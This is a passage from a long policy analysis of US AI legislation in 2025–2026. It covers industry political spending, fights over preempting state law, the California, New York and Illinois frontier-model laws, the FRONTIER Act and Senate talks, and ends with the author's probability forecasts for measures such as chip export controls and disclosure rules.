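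Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York state legislator who sponsored the state's law on frontier models and ran for Congress in Manhattan. SAN says the industry's side spent roughly $8 million against him, a very large sum for a House primary. The spending was also a sign to voters and reporters that AI investors feared him, which is useful publicity in a city where those investors are unpopular. Bores was running for the seat of Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring. His rivals included Micah Lasher, whom Nadler endorsed, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy. Nadler's endorsement and Schlossberg's family connection could also have affected the result, so nobody could tell from the vote count alone what effect the $8 million had.

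The cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign presents the same difficulty. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Porter came third, but she was already behind Adam Schiff, a better-funded Democrat whose advertisements helped raise the profile of the leading Republican. Fairshake's money may have hurt her, but the result does not measure Californians' views on cryptocurrency, because hardly anyone asked them to vote on that issue.

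Super PACs also choose their races, which makes their win rates misleading. Suppose a fund backs ten candidates who would each have had an 80% chance of winning without it. It can expect about eight wins and can advertise an 80% success rate without having changed any result. A fund that opposes strong candidates might lose most of its races even if its spending took many votes from them. To estimate the effect of the money, researchers would need to compare similar districts with and without it, or persuade a fund to choose at random where to show its advertisements.

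The industry's money may have most of its effect on politicians it is never spent against. If candidates take the advice that Casar complained of and keep quiet about AI, the industry wins without spending anything in those districts, and the effect doesn't show up in election results. Leicht's argument that donors do best on quiet issues implies the same thing, since candidates' silence helps keep an issue quiet. It is better to look for the effect in what legislators do before the money arrives, such as whether they drop a bill or remove their names from one after a fund announces its targets.

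## What the coalitions have blocked and passed

Since 2025, opponents on the left and right have twice worked together to keep preemption of state AI laws out of major bills that Congress later passed, but no coalition has yet passed a federal law on frontier models. Three states, all run by Democrats, have passed their own laws on frontier models.

### How 99 senators came to agree

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to adopt, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill, then said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

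The Senate took up the bill under reconciliation, the procedure for budget bills, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal broadband funding. States that wanted a share of the new funds would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Because opponents could not filibuster the bill, they needed a majority to remove the clause. Republicans held 53 seats, and four of their votes would be enough if the other 47 senators all voted for removal.

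Several Republicans had reasons to help. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended their states' power to legislate. Forty attorneys general from both parties feared losing laws against deepfakes and scams. Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a 2024 Tennessee law that stops people from using AI to copy musicians' voices.

At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. The exemptions applied only if a law did not unduly burden AI, and critics said this would let companies challenge almost any law. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later and joined Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The amendment passed 99 to 1 on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against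 it.

The vote count exaggerates how many senators objected, because Cruz voted to remove his own moratorium clause once he saw it would lose. The vote is better evidence that a handful of Republicans had made the moratorium impossible to pass, and that few of their colleagues wanted to go on record defending it.

Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that Senate leader John Thune called the proposal "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". It also cites *Forbes* on a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws. Blocking the proposal was easier this time because a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, which requires Democratic support.

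### The order against state laws

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works through pressure:

1. The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
2. The Commerce Department lists the state laws it considers most burdensome.
3. States with laws on the list can lose leftover broadband money, and other agencies look for grants they could withhold.
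4. Two federal regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, consider whether their own powers override some state rules.
5. White House advisers draft a preemption law for Congress.

The lawsuits need a legal basis that the order can't supply. One argument is that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A California law on AI developers, many of which have their headquarters there, should be easier to defend against that argument.

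The order did not stop Democratic states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) later the same month, and Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI law in 2026. The order may have had more influence on Republican legislators, who have more to lose from defying Trump than Hochul does, but one case from Utah is only weak evidence of this. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator there, proposed making large AI developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed his bill outright, and the bill did not become law.

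The advisers' proposal came out in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the White House as calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate. But the framework would let states keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and their zoning power over data centres. Those exceptions suggest that the White House had learned which parts of the 2025 coalition were too risky to fight.

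### What the states passed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main rule requires each large developer to publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes these as risks of more than fifty deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, such as from new biological weapons or attacks on power grids. The plan must also explain who inside the company is responsible, how the company protects unreleased model weights, and how it would respond to an incident.

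The New York and Illinois laws have much the same structure. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and impose their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
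| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

California's Senate gave SB 53 its final approval 29 to 8, close to the chamber's balance of 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans. New York's vote was much more bipartisan. In June 2025, the RAISE Act passed the state Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 of the 63 Senate seats and 103 of the 150 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it.

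New York legislators voted for a stronger bill than the one that took effect. The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2025 that the bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to California's, which removed the ban on risky releases. California's legislators had similarly left the liability rules of the vetoed SB 1047 out of SB 53. In both states, the governor's veto power did more to weaken the bill than Republican opposition did.

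No Republican-controlled state appears in FPF's comparison of frontier laws. The nearest equivalent is probably the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, discriminate unlawfully or produce sexual images of children, among other things. It applies to companies of any size but doesn't require safety plans, tests or incident reports. Legislators dropped an early version's duty of reasonable care for AI used in important decisions.

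Texas's law has a different purpose, which is to prevent intentional harm. A developer that carelessly released a model able to help build a biological weapon would probably not violate it. Republicans can evidently pass AI laws, but those laws are mostly about misconduct and children.

Virginia legislators considered licensing outside examiners but settled for a study of the idea, a common result when people like a policy in general but can't agree on the details. Illinois remains the only state to require audits.

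### Data centres and local vetoes

Local campaigns against data centres have united left and right more successfully than campaigns for AI safety laws have. In a 2025 report, Data Center Watch found that about 55% of the officials who had publicly opposed projects in their districts were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. The Republicans tended to object to tax breaks and strain on the electricity grid, and the Democrats to environmental damage and the use of water and other resources.

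The coalitions don't have to settle those differences to block a project. A developer usually needs a permit, a zoning change or a water connection, and a council can stop the project by refusing one, without anyone having to write an alternative. A city council also has no filibuster, and its members may know the people who would live beside the site.

In October 2025, former senator Kyrsten Sinema, lobbying for a data-centre developer, warned officials in Chandler, Arizona, that federal preemption was coming. She advised them to approve the project while they could still set the terms. The council unanimously rejected it in December. Contrary to her warning, the White House's plan left zoning to state and local governments.

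A local refusal may only move a project elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a huge data centre. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer then pursued it outside the city limits.

Opponents can also win everything they asked for without making AI safer. This limits what safety advocates can expect from the alliance, though it does show them how useful it is when someone local can refuse approval.

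### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began with a 269-page draft, released in June 2026. It had sections on education, research and work as well as the rules on frontier models. One section would have required employers to give 60 days' notice when AI was a substantial factor in a mass lay-off. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the sponsors argued that an AI law had to come from both parties to survive changes of government.

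State legislators had already written much of their text. Bullock found parts of the disclosure section copied almost word for word from SB 53. In its own proposal that same week, which Khan examines, OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism", in which Congress turns state laws into national ones. The states' success therefore gave Congress a model, but it also gave preemption a new purpose, because the federal law would replace the state laws it copied.

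Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. He said the draft turned the minimum set by state laws into a maximum.

In July the sponsors introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which now has the number H.R. 9925. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it would cover "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill text on Trahan's website sorts developers into three tiers:

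- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold.
- A large frontier developer has also, over the past three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety plan and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Federally licensed examiners must also assess whether its precautions are good enough.

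Because of the revenue tests, a laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on a frontier model and sold nothing would not have to publish a safety plan or undergo an audit. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. This should reassure libertarians who expect rules to spread to smaller companies, but it will worry safety advocates, because better training methods will let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

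Examiners would have to ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People who disagree about AI's benefits will probably disagree about the answer, even if they agree on the test results. A developer could use an optimistic forecast of medical discoveries to justify a fairly large risk.

The bill's strongest provision is a power to issue emergency orders. If the Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the department can suspend the model's release, development or internal use. This first order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the department must justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the department can renew it if it makes a new finding. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

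During the first 45 days, a court could hear only constitutional objections. Libertarians have good reason to dislike that. But the bill also makes this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export law for that purpose, as they seem to have done with Anthropic's models in June. AI companies might reasonably accept a strong government power with written limits if it protects them from improvised restrictions.

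The revision softened some of the opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation had rejected the earlier draft, but in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* it asked for amendments instead. It still objected to preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

The bill did not get a committee vote before the midterms. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The old bill expires with this Congress, so the new text is mostly a starting point for the next Congress in January.

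### The Senate talks

Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked on a separate Senate bill. Stan, relaying a Reuters report that cited two Senate aides and two other people, describes terms that would have gone further than the House's June draft. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, but nobody had published a text showing which ones.

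The talks went from promising to stuck within three weeks. On 10 September, senators thought they might introduce a bill the following week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By the next day, Cantwell had publicly raised concerns (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*), and senators were arguing over how far the bill should go. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, but who would run the tests was still in dispute.

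Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed at the end of the month that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said. He added that the committee could now take it up only in the lame-duck session, between the election and the new Congress.

Cruz had cancelled an earlier committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. This fits Anton Leicht's warning that more popular causes will push frontier safety aside. A Democrat will chair the committee from January. Cantwell, its senior Democrat and one of the doubters, would normally get the job and would then decide whether the bill moved forward.

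### Two bills without the trade

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a simpler bill, S. 2938, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs the laboratories that maintain American nuclear weapons. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part before deploying them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials would use what they learned to propose permanent rules to Congress. The bill would not override state laws.

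A year later the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They argued that the summer's break-ins had removed any doubt about what AI agents could do. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, indicated that the House would not act before the election and warned against stifling innovation.

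Hawley and Blumenthal come closest to a coalition of the populist right and the left that could pass a law, since they have agreed on a bill that includes penalties. The bill neither regulates the content of a model's output nor depends on a treaty with China, two subjects that usually split such partners. Although its two sponsors are well known, it has no visible bloc of Republican votes, and Republican leaders refused to schedule it.

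Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development while a new agency wrote rules. It offers the industry nothing in return, and Congress has not passed it. In early December Sanders called AI a national emergency and again asked for both the pause and the ban, Newsweek reported. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told the magazine it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for a mandatory industry-wide pause. Congress could create one by passing a bill like theirs, so her doubt is a better argument against expecting officials to order a pause under existing law than against the bill.

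Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would be open to a verifiable, "truly global" pause that included China, but thought one unlikely. A company that sets this condition can endorse a pause in principle without supporting any bill Congress could pass alone.

### A caucus on AI safety

In late 2026, Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia joined Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress specifically for the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides rejected the "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI, which puts the group closer to Trahan's position than to Casar's.

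A caucus is an informal group of members. It can arrange briefings, agree on a text and find sponsors for it, but it can't subpoena witnesses or send a bill to the floor. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants a stronger body, a joint House-Senate committee on AI modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. The atomic energy committee could write bills and send them to both chambers, a power that joint committees rarely have. An AI committee with the same power could settle some disagreements between the chambers before either voted, but the chairs of existing committees would lose authority to it and might well resist.

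Solender reports that Ted Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan House select committee. Solender also notes that Congress's largest recent bipartisan laws came after crises, including the pandemic. The summer's break-ins led to letters, a caucus and plans for committees, but no law, apparently because the crisis was not large enough.

### Preemption as the price

Most of the serious attempts at a bipartisan deal in 2026 included preemption of state laws, because many Republicans and companies want that most from Congress. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered almost no federal rules in return, but in the June draft he accepted compulsory disclosure and audits. Trahan, who had favoured more oversight, accepted limits on state laws after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities.

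A state that gives up its audit law to get a competent federal regulator might gain more safety than it loses. Bullock argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, only the federal government will have the money, experts and legal powers to deal with it. Agencies can't acquire that expertise in a few months, so he wants them to start now with fairly modest rules. But the regulator might not be competent, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns.

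With each attempt, supporters of preemption have claimed fewer subjects, though not always for less time:

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | Ten years | Senate removed it |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | The same, with exceptions for children and likenesses | Five years | Blackburn withdrew |
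| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Sponsors replaced it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | No end date | Committee did not vote before the midterms |

The FRONTIER Act comes close to the like-for-like exchange that Bullock recommended. It expressly protects state laws on children, which should matter to religious conservatives. States could also keep regulating how people use AI. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says that state attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal penalties.

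The sponsors offset the narrower scope by dropping the three-year limit, so states could not legislate on these subjects again unless Congress changed the law. They also left out the provision on notice of AI lay-offs, one of the few parts of the June draft that gave unions a reason to support it.

A deal like this appeals to moderates because each side gets something. Many progressives and populists compare it with the current state laws, which they can still strengthen. The two groups may disagree completely about the ideal federal law and still both prefer no deal. If the tech right also thinks the federal rules are too strict, only the moderates are left to support the deal.

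A bill that keeps all 56 Senate Democrats needs four Republicans to reach 60 votes, plus one more for every Democrat that preemption drives away. If 20 progressives left, the sponsors would need 24 of the 44 Republicans. If eight populist Republicans also refused, the sponsors would need two-thirds of the remaining 36. Preemption is therefore a poor way to win votes unless it brings in a large share of Republicans.

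Preemption may be more useful for winning Trump's signature than for winning votes. Trump has wanted it since 2025, and a bill without it could reach 60 votes with four Republicans and still be vetoed. The sponsors therefore have a reason to keep offering preemption even when it loses them votes.

As written, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing the rules it displaces as soon as it became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits. California could lose its disclosure rules months before the federal ones began. Congress could close this gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement took effect. Companies would still get a single national standard, but later. If they refused to wait, that would suggest some of them wanted the gap.

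## Which safety measures are likely to survive

By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing new limits on chip exports, while the main bills on frontier models had stalled. Members of both parties had sponsored both kinds of bill, so bipartisan support can't explain the difference. The encryption fight, the polls and the record in Congress suggest seven tests that explain it better.

### Seven tests

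1. Which groups object, and on what ground. A group that dislikes how a rule works may accept another version, but a group that rejects the rule's purpose won't. Much of the anger at the Great American AI Act was about preemption, which a sponsor can rewrite.
2. Whether the rule governs company conduct, publication or hardware. Limits on publication invite free speech lawsuits, and hardware rules invite the fewest.
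3. Whether a chokepoint exists, meaning a stage at which a few companies handle something that everyone else needs. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, divide the industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and warn that rules aimed at the early stages are blunter. A chip rule is fairly easy to enforce at the factory, but it can't separate a hospital's use of a chip from an army's.
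4. Whether industry is split. Computer companies were nearly unanimous against the Clipper chip. AI companies disagree with one another about most of the measures here.
5. Whether public support holds when pollsters name the costs or offer an alternative.
6. Whether the rule needs a new statute. In 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, to make developers report on their most powerful models. That spared him a vote in Congress, but it also let Donald Trump revoke the order on his first day back in office.
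7. Whether the rule comes with preemption of state laws. Leicht thinks most of the groups that fought the 2025 moratorium, including unions and child-safety campaigners, would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier models.

| Measure | What it governs | Chokepoint | Industry | Support once costs are named | New statute | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Hardware | Strong | Split | Unclear | Not needed | No |
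| Chip location checks | Hardware | Strong at sale, weaker abroad | Opposition softening | Unclear | Probably not needed | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Conduct | The employer | Mostly quiet | Unclear | Needed | Only inside a larger bill |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Conduct | A few developers | Split | Probably holds | Mostly needed | Yes, in the leading bill |
| Independent testing | Conduct | A few developers | Split over who tests | Holds | Needed | Yes, in the leading bill |
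| Power to block releases | Conduct, or publication if the model is open | Strong for hosted models only | Split | Unclear | Needed for a general power | Yes, in the leading bill |
| Duty of care | Conduct | A few developers | Mostly wary | Unclear | Needed | Yes, in the Senate draft |
| Limits on open weights | Publication | Only before release | Split | Unclear | Needed for a ban at home | Not necessarily |
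| Superintelligence ban | Conduct | A few developers, at home only | Mostly opposed | Falls sharply | Needed | No |

The tests clearly failed in one case. Chip export controls would have scored just as well in December 2025, when negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. A good score seems to mean that a measure can pass once something forces a decision, but it doesn't predict when that will happen.

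### The forecasts

The probabilities below are the author's judgement, not the output of a statistical model. Each is the chance that a new, binding federal rule of that kind will be law by 31 December 2027, even if companies have longer to comply. "New" means that Congress or an agency adopted it after 5 December 2026. The probabilities exclude voluntary standards, orders to a single company, and statutes that tell an agency to write a rule it hasn't finished.

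| Measure | Likeliest objectors | Design change that could win some of them over | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Chip makers, the tech right | An expiry date | 85% |
| Chip location checks | Chip makers, foreign buyers, decentralists | A ban on remote shutdown in the same law | 40% |
| Whistleblower protection | Companies worried about trade secrets | Protection for reports to officials, but not for leaks to rivals | 30% |
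| Disclosure and incident reporting | Libertarians, and unions and populists if it displaces state laws | State rules that stay in force until the federal ones start | 25% |
| Independent testing | The tech right, decentralists | Federally licensed examiners, with help for small developers to pay them | 20% |
| Power to block releases | Libertarians, the tech right, progressives who distrust Trump | Short orders that lapse unless a court extends them | 10% |
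| Duty of care | Libertarians, most developers | A presumption of care for developers that follow listed practices | 5% |
| Limits on open weights | Decentralists, libertarians, start-ups, universities | The same tests for open and closed models, above a high threshold | 3% |
| Superintelligence ban | The tech right, most developers, security conservatives | A start date that depends on China adopting the same ban | Under 1% |

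Most bills fail, so estimates of a safety measure's chances should start low. Congress enacts only about 2% of the bills its members introduce, although it folds others into larger laws. States enact a larger share. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, or about one in eight.

### Why chip controls lead

Congressional leaders have agreed to add three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out their terms:

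- The AI Overwatch Act would stop companies from selling China chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would tell the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML.

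On 3 December, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the leaders needed. He had not signalled support for the bills before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Nvidia scandal helped a plan that already existed. Lawmakers were already trying to add the same three measures to the defence bill in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). In November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the company reinstated him 11 days later. Speaker Mike Johnson meanwhile spoke of a growing consensus for limits, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026). Supporters were well placed to use the scandal because the measures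 were popular and already drafted, and there was a bill to carry them.

Some conservatives still object to the chip clauses. The columnist Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wanted the defence bill to pass without them because he thought they would harm the industry. Nvidia has become a less convincing opponent. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million fighting his earlier bill and now claimed to support it. Days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced that companies renting out its chips abroad must install software that can track the chips for US government audits. Nvidia's main remaining objection to location checks had been that chip owners couldn't refuse them, but these companies can't refuse its tracking software either.

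Trump could veto the defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution doubts that he will, because the president wants more defence spending and money for the war with Iran (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Trump did veto a defence bill in December 2020, over other issues, and Congress overrode him within days.

The export limit has an estimated 85% chance of staying in the final text, since leaders could still drop it as they did a year ago. If it stays, the bill has an estimated 95% chance of becoming law, which gives the limit about an 81% chance of being enacted in this bill. If the limit fails this month, supporters can try again in next year's defence bill, which raises the overall chance to about 85%.

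Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave a lower forecast, telling Marketplace that there was as much as a 65% chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. His forecast requires two measures to pass and the 85% forecast requires only one, but this explains little of the gap because measures in the same bill mostly pass or fail together. The larger reasons are probably Scott's approval, which became public the same day, and the extra year that the 85% forecast allows. Anyone who trusts Steinhauser's contacts in Congress more than this analysis has reason to go below 85%.

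Location checks are much less likely to survive than export limits, even though the same bill would carry both. After Congress passed the law, the Commerce Department would have to write the rule, and the author gives it a 60% chance of finishing by the end of 2027. The department could also settle for inventory monitoring and leave location checks optional, but the author puts the chance that it requires them at 85%. Combined with an 81% chance that the law passes, these estimates give location checks about a 40% chance (81% × 60% × 85%).

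### A disclosure law, step by step

A federal law on disclosure and incident reporting has to get through four stages. The percentage for each stage is the chance that the bill passes it, assuming it passed all the earlier ones.

1. A House committee approves the bill: 75%. Democrats will chair the committees from January, and Lori Trahan has promised a new text. But Democrats also have competing plans, and a chair may wait for the party's leaders to choose between them.
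2. The full House passes it: 80%. Democrats will have about 255 seats. The main danger is that the bill displaces state laws and progressives join Republicans against it.
3. In the Senate, 60 members vote to end debate on a text that the House also accepts: 40%. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive in mid-September, and the Senate talks stalled two weeks later.
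4. The bill becomes law, with Trump's signature or without it: 75%.

The product is 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.18, or 18%.

The last step uses a 75% chance that Trump signs the bill, even though he called the fear of AI a hoax. Republican senators don't like voting for a bill that their own president has promised to veto, so if enough of them have voted for this one, Trump has probably already signalled that he will accept it. Multiplying instead by the chance that he would sign an AI bill picked at random would make the forecast too low.

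The bill could also fail on its own and then become law as part of a larger bill. Leicht already wonders which committee chair will "keep the big AI bill of '27" out of the defence bill. If that route works in 10% of the 82% of cases where the separate bill fails, it adds about 8 points to the 18% chance that the bill passes alone. The total is 26%, which the table rounds to 25%.

The Senate estimate is the least certain. Lowering it from 40% to 20% cuts the separate bill's chance from 18% to 9%, and raising it to 60% increases that chance to 27%. Trump's position has a larger effect than either step alone because it would change both the Senate vote and the last step. If he promised to sign, the estimates would rise to 70% for the Senate vote and 95% for the last step, giving the bill a 40% chance. If he promised a veto, they would drop to 15% and 5%, and the bill's chance would be less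 than half of one percent. The 18% estimate therefore rests mostly on a guess that Trump is slightly less likely than not to end up supporting the bill.

Published forecasts on frontier rules tend to use words instead of numbers, which makes them hard to compare. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the midterms "could bring a federal standard". That wording is compatible with a 25% chance and with almost any other probability. Such forecasts also go out of date quickly. Gold called the Senate bill the most likely route to action in 2026, and the talks stalled less than three weeks later.

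### The rest of the ranking

Whistleblower protection faces the least opposition of any measure on frontier models. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who once wanted to restrict encryption, introduced a whistleblower bill in 2025 with senators from both parties. The June draft of the Great American AI Act incorporated several bipartisan bills, including whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

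A bill with few opponents still needs someone to find it time on the floor. Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). A popular proposal to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the creators passed the Senate in January 2026, but it had gone no further by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Half of the author's 30% estimate for whistleblower protections comes from the chance that they join a larger frontier bill, and half from the chance that they pass separately.

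Compulsory testing and a power to block releases depend heavily on the disclosure bill, since the FRONTIER Act contains all three. The author gives a disclosure law about a 25% chance of passing and, if it passes, about a 65% chance of including compulsory tests and a 35% chance of including a blocking power. This would put testing at about 16%, but the author raises it to 20% because a separate testing law is possible, and Trump might like one that put his own officials in charge. The blocking power gets 10%. Because the three measures could pass together, the chance that at least one becomes law is only a little above 25%, and adding the three estimates would badly overstate it.

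A duty of care is less likely to survive because developers can't know in advance what it will require of them. Listing practices that count as careful would reassure developers, but progressives and some safety advocates would see the list as a shield against lawsuits. California and Texas both retreated from rules of this kind, which fits CSIS's finding that the strictest state bills failed.

Limits on open weights fail most of the tests. They would restrict publication, unite decentralists with libertarians, and leave Chinese models available to download. Congress may well stop federal agencies from using Chinese models, but that would be a government purchasing rule and would not count here. Trump would almost certainly veto the superintelligence ban, and its sponsors are far short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override him.

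### After a rule becomes law

A measure can become law and still achieve very little, so ranking the measures by whether they would last and work changes their order somewhat.

Courts are the main threat to rules about what people may say or publish. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal judges have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws were broad enough to deter parody and satire. Limits on open weights would face a similar challenge, with an uncertain result. A disclosure rule is more likely to survive a challenge if it requires facts, such as which tests a developer ran, than if it requires the developer's opinion about how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. Chip controls are the safest, partly because Congress has exempted export decisions from most of the ordinary grounds for suing an agency.

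Weak enforcement is a bigger threat to chip controls. Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China despite existing limits. Lawmakers have also demanded more oversight of how the Commerce Department handles exports (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). The FRONTIER Act would rely on the same department. A fine of $1 million a day costs a company nothing if officials never impose it, and Curl and Rozenshtein treat the certainty of a penalty as separate from its size.

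Congress is unlikely to repeal any measure it passes, because the filibuster and the veto protect an existing law as well as they block a new one. Regulations have less protection, as the fate of Biden's rule on model weights showed. Adding an expiry date to the Blackwell limit makes it easier to pass, but also makes it the measure most likely to disappear, because it can lapse without a vote. If the limit starts around the new year and lasts only the minimum of 18 months, it will lapse in the middle of 2028, during a presidential campaign.

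Delay is a less visible way to weaken a rule. Colorado enacted its law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, then postponed the law's main requirements until at least June 2026, and companies used the time to argue for changes. Disclosure rules would probably start on time, but licensed testing might not, because rules that begin with publishing a document are harder to postpone than rules that require new institutions.

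The author guesses that a disclosure law passed in 2027 would have an 85% chance of still being in force at the end of 2028, but only a 50% chance that officials would by then have used it to penalise anyone or make a developer correct a report. Combining that 50% with the 25% chance of enactment gives about a one-in-eight chance that a federal disclosure rule will have been passed and visibly enforced by then.

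### How a shock would change the ranking

Two kinds of shock could make these forecasts wrong. One is an incident in which an AI system kills dozens of people or does more than $1 billion in damage, the threshold several of the bills set for a catastrophe. The other is a slump that hits AI companies hard. Technology shares already lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the midterms, according to Smith. The table shows which way each group would probably move.

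| Group | After a major incident | In a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarians | Some accept narrow emergency powers, while others warn against haste | Firmer against new costs |
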